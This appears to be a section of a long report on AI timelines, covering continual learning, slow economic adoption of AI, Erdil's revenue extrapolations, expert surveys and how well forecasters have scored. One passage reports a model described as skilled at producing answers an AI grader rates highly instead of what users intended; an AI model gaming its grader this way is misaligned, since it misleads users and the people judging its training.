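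Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used AI companies' spending as further evidence. Companies were paying suppliers to build environments in which models could practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn as people do, because they could then pick up such skills on the job. But a company might pay for practice environments to improve its product this year, even if it expects a more general solution soon.

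People in the AI industry disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected companies to release partial, flawed versions well before any model learned as people do, so there may be no clear date when the problem is solved.

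Patel also pointed out that an AI able to learn on the job could combine what all its copies had learned in different jobs, and might then become superintelligent quite quickly. Someone who accepts the whole argument should therefore expect AI to disappoint employers until it can learn on the job, and then to improve very fast. Mowshowitz lists Patel among the people who moved towards shorter timelines in November 2026 after METR's study of Anthropic.

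### Can companies train judgement directly?

AI companies can train models directly on work that is harder to check than mathematics and code, with experts rating the answers or another model grading them against written criteria, so they don't have to rely on skill carrying over. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that companies would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

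Direct training depends on good grading. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at producing answers an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. If graders reward answers that merely look good, more training could raise scores without improving judgement.

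Short timelines don't require AI to learn every job, however. If models become good enough at AI research, they could help find better ways to train models for everything else. OpenAI's 46% is more relevant to short timelines than a low score in, say, law or sales, because it measures the work that could speed up AI development.

Recent agents have also managed far longer projects than many people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points out that METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Other agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Either would take a person weeks or months. These projects show that AI can keep a long piece of work on course, but Cotra calls them very well specified.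 People had already settled what a browser or compiler should do.

Original mathematics is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer can check a finished proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. But before there is a proof to check, someone has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and Claude's part in this one is evidence that AI can contribute to such decisions when the reward is far off. Bad decisions are still easier to recover from in mathematics than in much other work. A failed line of proof wastes only time and computing power, and a mathematician can try another the same day, whereas a company that develops the wrong drug may not find out for years.

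## How quickly would capable AI change the economy?

An early date for AGI doesn't imply an early date for transformative AI. After AI gains a new ability, a company has to build a product around it, people have to decide to use that product, and organisations have to change how they work. If these steps take twenty years, AI that matches human experts in 2028 won't transform the economy until the late 2040s. People who expect a much shorter delay think AI could do a lot of this work itself.

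Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They think the transformation would be slow even if AI's abilities improved arbitrarily fast, because the delays come after AI gains those abilities. The table follows their four stages, with examples from Narayanan's slides on the essay.

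| Stage | Example | Sources of delay | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Chips, new ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable models, unwritten knowledge | Trials with working professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Old habits, learning time | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Company structures, laws, social norms | Productivity, employment |

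Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers. Telephone automation took even longer. According to Rinehart (2024), inventors had built automatic switchboards by the 1880s, yet the United States had some 180,000 human operators in the 1930s and didn't replace its last manual switchboard until 1991. But we can't infer the length of a typical delay from one slow case.

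### Reliability, liability and trust

Errors can do serious harm in medicine, law and finance, so organisations in these fields adopt new methods slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

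Narayanan's July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* gives newer evidence. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company could safely hand those tasks over. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case someone would have to check everything.

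Rules about who is responsible can limit the use of even a reliable system. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical-device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

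Outside medicine, a commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that AI projects remain pilots until an institution clearly takes responsibility for the results. Organisations that help firms adopt AI told the OECD that managers were often unsure AI would pay for itself, and that many firms lacked the skills and data to use it. Labour rules can also be an obstacle. The head of the freight company Flexport said a large European logistics firm had told him it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, 2026).

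Software engineering is a good test of the argument, because AI is strong at coding and programmers have adopted it quickly. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering the software, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for mistakes. If AI did all the coding instantly and the other work took as long as before, an engineer could do at most 1.5 times as much work.

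Cheaper work can also increase demand. Employment of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. These cases show that AI can become very good at a task without eliminating the occupation. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do every part of the job, including deciding and checking.

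### Erdil's case for 2045

Ege Erdil's argument for long timelines is also about the economy, but he doubts that AI is close to having all the necessary abilities. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating all remote work, so Erdil prefers to extrapolate from revenue. Americans in jobs that could be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and he estimates the worldwide total at roughly $20 trillion. If AI did all this work, its annual revenue might reach a similar figure. Nvidia's revenue would have reached that level in seven or eight years at its past growth rate, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but growth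 slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom. His preferred forecast assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before.

We can repeat the calculation with newer figures. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. To reach $20 trillion, that must grow 200-fold, which takes 7.6 doublings:

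| Time taken by the next doubling | Growth never slows | Growth slows as Erdil assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | spring 2030 | mid-2043 |
| 12 months | early 2034 | about 2060 |

Forecasters who start from the same revenue and initial growth rate can get 2030 or 2043, depending on whether they assume growth will slow. Erdil's forecast allows for fast growth in 2026, so that growth doesn't refute it. The $20 trillion target may also be too high. Competition could push the price of AI's work far below the wages it replaces, and AI could then automate all remote work while generating much less revenue.

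Erdil's other main reason is that success on narrow tasks is a misleading guide to how cheap and fast AI will be at everything else. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and in early 2025 were less than 10 times faster at compiling a research report. Erdil explains this with Moravec's paradox, the idea that the tasks evolution has made easy for us are the hardest for machines. He expects AI's advantage to keep shrinking as it takes on work that involves images, long documents and many steps. Supporters of long timelines disagree among themselves about the paradox. Narayanan calls it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 piece included in *At a glance*, his and Kapoor's list of their essays.

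If AI has no efficiency advantage over the brain, automating all remote work will take an enormous number of chips. Erdil puts the brain's computing power at 10^15 operations per second, about the same as one Nvidia H100 chip. He treats the year when AI chips match the combined computing power of all human brains as a natural crossover point, and expects it to come within about 20 years. The most recent estimates put about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, enough to match the brains of one in every 500 people alive. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match all 8 billion brains in about seven years, much sooner than Erdil expected. But that growth would require trillions of dollars in yearly investment, which may not be available around 2030.

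AI's current weaknesses can also disappear faster than forecasters expect. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI later made that assumption obsolete. The lack of an ability in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI will still lack it in 2036.

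Erdil published this forecast in April 2025, before most of the revenue growth and before METR's study of Anthropic. It shouldn't be quoted as his current view without checking whether he has changed his mind. The forecast is about remote work, and he expects wider effects later. In a podcast discussion published by Epoch AI, he gave roughly 2055 to 2060 as his median estimate for when the American economy will grow by more than 5% a year.

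### Work that happens in the physical world

Jobs that could be done from home account for 46% of American wages, by the estimate Erdil uses. The other 54% goes to people such as nurses, builders and drivers, who must be physically present to do their work. If wages are a fair guide to the amount of work, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, then automating all remote work would let output rise to at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times its present level. Reaching that limit would require everyone who lost a remote job to move into physical work. Going beyond it would require robots or much better tools for physical workers.

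Self-driving cars show why robots may take longer to develop than software. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving allowed them to collect better data, but it took them more than two decades because they couldn't let cars that drove badly practise on public roads. Better simulations might shorten the process for other robots, to the extent that what they learn in simulation carries over to real surroundings.

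Some research has a similar limit. Narayanan notes that new medical treatments often need clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. AI could design better drugs and discard bad ones sooner, but researchers would still have to wait to see what a drug does to patients. An AI that surpassed every biologist in 2028 might therefore lead to few approved treatments before the late 2030s, unless regulators changed the rules.

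### Why AI might spread faster

Earlier technologies needed new wires, machines or buildings, but AI reaches anyone with an internet connection as soon as a company releases it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". People with access to a tool may not use it, and those who try it may not reorganise their work around it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to reasoning models, fewer than 1% of them used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one delay, but think it has sped up diffusion only slightly.

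A stronger argument for speed is that AI can help with its own adoption. Old software often slows adoption because it is hard to add anything new to it. Mowshowitz reports that the networking company Cisco plans to have two people use AI to rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, though the project's leader first has four weeks to show that it can be done. Investment also helps. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. AI companies are spending some of their money on adoption. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to help the machinery maker John Deere advise farmers on pesticides.

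Patel blames slow uptake on models' inability to learn on the job, and calls the adoption explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He draws on an argument by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy quickly, without anyone redesigning it for them, because they can learn what a job requires, ask questions and start businesses. AI that truly matched people could do the same, so companies would adopt it quickly.

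Byrnes's comparison with immigrants works best where employers are free to hire anyone. Immigrant doctors need licences, and courts can hold them responsible for their mistakes. A country would have to decide whether an AI could hold a licence and who would pay when it caused harm. But new companies could avoid many of the other delays. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, suggested that companies might build themselves around AI from the start, with no old structure to reform. If they could offer the same service much more cheaply, their competitors would have to change or lose customers.

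Narayanan replies, in part, that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for democratic government, however well the AI behaved, and that governments can prevent it. His forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on governments choosing to keep people in charge. If some didn't, companies in their countries might automate much faster and put pressure on the rest.

### What the data show so far

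By late 2026 AI companies were earning more than most forecasters had expected, while the wider economy looked fairly ordinary. In May the journalist Derek Thompson observed that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI (cited in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, 2026). In October Todd likewise saw no large effect on GDP or employment.

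These facts are consistent because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output and about 0.5% of the wages Erdil counts for remote work. AI revenue could double several more times and still be a small part of the economy.

The share of work that uses AI is also small. Todd puts it at 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% or so that most forecasters had expected. A 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that people used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that this raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, or a quarter of the share of hours. If the same ratio applied to 5.7% of tasks, productivity would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in growth could easily hide.

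Today's small effect doesn't rule out a large one soon. At the same ratio, adding three percentage points to one year's growth would take a 12-point rise in the share of work that uses AI. If AI did the tasks outright and people moved on to equally valuable work, the gain would be closer to the full rise in that share, so a rise of about three points would be enough.

Many large companies still use little AI. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted in November, the economist Samuel Hammond said only about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had adopted AI, and that their spending on it was very low. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he sometimes came across Fortune 100 companies that had no coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this as evidence that adoption is slow. Someone who expects rapid change can reply that AI companies have earned $100 billion a year from a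 market they have barely entered.

A quiet economy in 2026 is weak evidence for either side, because both expected one. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people from both camps agreed that AI would act mostly as an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor had already predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025.

### What would tell the two views apart

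Revenue should be better evidence about timelines by mid-2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled every six months from July 2026, it would reach $1.6 trillion by July 2028. If the first doubling took six months and growth then slowed as Erdil assumes, it would reach about $700 billion by the same date. Even the lower figure would be extraordinary for two companies, so very fast revenue growth is compatible with a long timeline.

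The depth of use will matter more than the number of users. Todd forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. A much higher share, especially in companies that let AI finish tasks without checking each one, would suggest that the delays Narayanan describes were shrinking. Reliability is also worth tracking. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. So if reliability scores improve but companies change little about how they work, that would suggest that liability and organisation are the real obstacles.

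Employment figures are hard to interpret because interest rates and company finances also affect hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at software layoffs that companies had attributed to AI and found financial pressure behind every case they examined. The clearest evidence for rapid change would be an occupation where output rose for several years while employment and wages fell, particularly software engineering, where AI has had the most time to have an effect. If the number of engineers kept growing while AI took over deciding and delivering as well as coding, Narayanan's case would be stronger.

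We would learn the most from the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 if nobody slows development. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although Narayanan expects that even this wouldn't suddenly put people out of work. If companies still took years to reorganise around each new model after such a system appeared, that would support their view. If the system found ways round the delays within months, by running new companies or making robots useful much sooner, the gap between AGI and transformative AI could be far shorter than the forty years electricity took.

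## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Many readers can't judge the arguments about chips, research and adoption themselves, so they ask what experts expect. Expert forecasts range from the late 2020s to the next century. These forecasts come from different groups, were made at different times, and refer to different milestones.

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers almost identical questions in four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences by 2023. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

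The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also includes superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a much smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews reached 103 researchers in October 2026.

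Heads of AI companies tend to give their predictions in interviews and essays. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect human-level AI to arrive between 2026 and 2029. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

| Date | Group | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
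| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| 2025 | Company heads | AGI or human-level AI, by their own definitions | 2026 to 2030 (range of statements) |
| January 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | "Strong" AGI | November 2033 |
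| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | AI can fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| October 2026 | Cybernews' 103 researchers | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3 to 5 years away |

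LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the unconditional forecast is later. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must then agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057.

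The Cybernews answers show that people can hold these views loosely. About two-thirds of the researchers said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both.

### How the wording moves the answer

In 2023, researchers' forecasts for when every task and every occupation would be automated were 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and it was 56 years in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to differences in how the survey led up to the two questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That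 may have made them focus on the hardest cases.

An even smaller change of wording had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 or 50 years. For AI that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

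Even the combined date depends on choices made after the survey. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and estimated a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents what researchers believed more fairly than either 2047 or 2116 alone.

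Readers can also misunderstand a question that respondents understood. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after readers found such an error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Many people have made forecasts about the near future that can already be checked, unlike a forecast of AGI in 2050. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, the best guess was that it would take six to eighteen months.

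Some of the misses were large:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
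| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, he misread how scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects another two points each time will underestimate scores by more and more.

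Todd's evidence has limits. He made only five formal forecasts, of which three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. He also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

LEAP's latest survey suggests that experts were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in 2026. In April and May, its experts forecast that the best AI would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

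The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, which is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, which they spread over three or four years. Their answers imply that the doubling time would rise to about two and a half years or more as soon as 2026 ended. A few might have had a reason to expect this, such as a chip shortage. A simpler explanation is that people give cautious dates for distant milestones without checking them against their own short-term forecasts.

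The superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone. They now expect faster progress than the experts on both this question and AGI, so Todd's ranking may not hold for newer forecasts.

### The mathematics that arrived decades early

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a prize of $1 million, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, roughly 29 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI's AI produced a proof that solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

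Other groups came closer, but few expected anything so soon. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, Wladawsky-Berger reports forecasts of 81% from the most optimistic quarter of the panel and 30% from the least optimistic. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

Forecasting sites did little better. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved would be solved by AI (isinlor, 2020, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*). In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median date in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could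 resolve well after the proof is written.

One surprise is a reason to trust some forecasters more than others, but it doesn't prove that any of them was badly wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose we had thought two forecasters equally reliable, and one had given the event a 10% chance and the other 50%. After the event, the odds would be five to one in favour of the second forecaster's view of AI. AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, but we can't multiply the odds again for each one. The same few models solved them, so a forecaster who underestimated those models once would have underestimated them on the other problems too.

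Oddly, the researchers also expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but to take another 12 years to solve something like a Millennium problem. Perhaps they thought such problems might be too hard for anyone. But AI solved a problem of that kind while it still couldn't do many ordinary jobs.

This can support either side. If researchers were wrong about the milestone they thought hardest, they may be just as wrong about the easier ones, which would favour short timelines. But they may only have misjudged how well mathematics suits AI, and their dates for other work could still be about right. Todd's explanation of his mistake favours the first reading. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The proofs show that, at least in mathematics, AI crossed that gap quickly.

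### Failed predictions

Predictions that AI would soon match people have failed for sixty years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent, more recent predictions, five of which had reached their deadline by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 came true. The site graded the other four as misses: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Hinton's about radiologists.

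Five predictions are a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the boldest. Some misses were closer than others. Radiologists are still at work ten years after Hinton's warning, but Amodei was off by months, as Todd's rule of thumb would suggest. By 2026 even Narayanan, a leading sceptic, said that AI wrote most code.

Ordinary researchers have a better long-term record than famous individuals. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey after about six years and found the forecasts about right overall. Some expected milestones, such as folding laundry, hadn't been reached. Of 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about again in 2022 and 2023, researchers had moved 15 to later dates. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI.

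Forecasters may underestimate AI progress mainly on benchmarks. An analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Incentives and selection

Company heads have an incentive to give early dates because they raise money on the promise of what AI will do. A commenter on Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that this makes their statements weak evidence. But they also see unreleased models and internal data, and Todd found that their short-term forecasts had been only a little too optimistic. That record is less reassuring about AGI, because the risk of soon being proved wrong discourages executives from exaggerating about the next six months but not about 2030.

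Selection bias matters most for the AI safety leaders. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on AI safety, so we would expect leaders in that field to give early dates whatever the evidence. The 59 leaders surveyed were attending a summit on existential risks and had agreed to share their answers. Their definition of AGI included physical jobs, and several said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone, so a looser definition can't explain why their median was 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts.

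Critics suspect a similar bias in AI Impacts' surveys, because only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024 took part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and that few people who start the survey drop out. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety specialists can't have determined the result.

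The known biases may make the surveys' dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect capable AI sooner than other researchers do, and they were only 84% as likely as average to respond. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

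### Predicting test scores and predicting AGI

So far, people with short timelines have not forecast near-term AI progress more accurately than people with long ones. If they had, it would settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

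| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

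This group got the tests mostly right, unlike the forecasters Todd scored. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 had made bolder forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have very different timelines, and according to Epoch AI, a crucial reason is that they disagree about how much benchmarks tell us about progress towards AGI. If both correctly predict a benchmark score of 80%, neither has a reason to change his mind. Predicting scores accurately takes skill, but it can't show which of them is right about what the scores mean for AGI.

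Revenue is more informative because customers pay for work they find useful. Even this optimistic group expected only about half the revenue that arrived, partly because the survey used an out-of-date starting figure. Threefold growth in a year, the fastest that many respondents assumed, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. That weakens the argument that models are improving only at tests, though high revenue doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs.

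### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Expert opinion has changed direction repeatedly in two years. According to 80,000 Hours, timelines shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years.

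By late 2025, forecasters were lengthening their timelines. Models had become much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight, and the recent gains looked expensive to repeat. On Metaculus, the median date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year. 80,000 Hours recorded an explanation of this change on 29 January 2026, but by February it had to add an update because Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and experts were shortening their timelines again.

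The swing in November 2026 went further. After METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom still think in terms of years, not months. But the alarm had reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

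A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it today. Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction were probably too slow to change, while those that go back and forth may reflect overreactions to news. AI Impacts' surveys fit the first pattern, with the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moving from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts on Metaculus and in the AI industry fit the second pattern in 2025. 80,000 Hours suspects that people overreacted in both directions while models became a little more useful every month.

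The November swing had better evidence behind it than the earlier ones, because METR had measured a change in the rate of progress. But the people who reacted most strongly belong to a small community and were responding to the same heavily redacted report, so their changes of mind are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

### How far should the record move a forecast?

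Someone who has underestimated AI should probably move their dates earlier, but by how much depends on what they think still stands between today's AI and AGI. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2050, 24 years away, and that measurable milestones have been arriving r times as fast as the forecaster expected. Let m be the share of the 24 years that the forecaster had allowed for progress of this measurable kind. The rest is for things that tests don't track, such as judgement or learning on the job. If only the measurable part speeds up, then

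new wait = 24 × (m/r + 1 − m)

| Share of the wait that tests track (m) | Progress twice as fast as expected | Progress four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2038 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2044 | 2041 |
| 20% | about 2048 | about 2046 |

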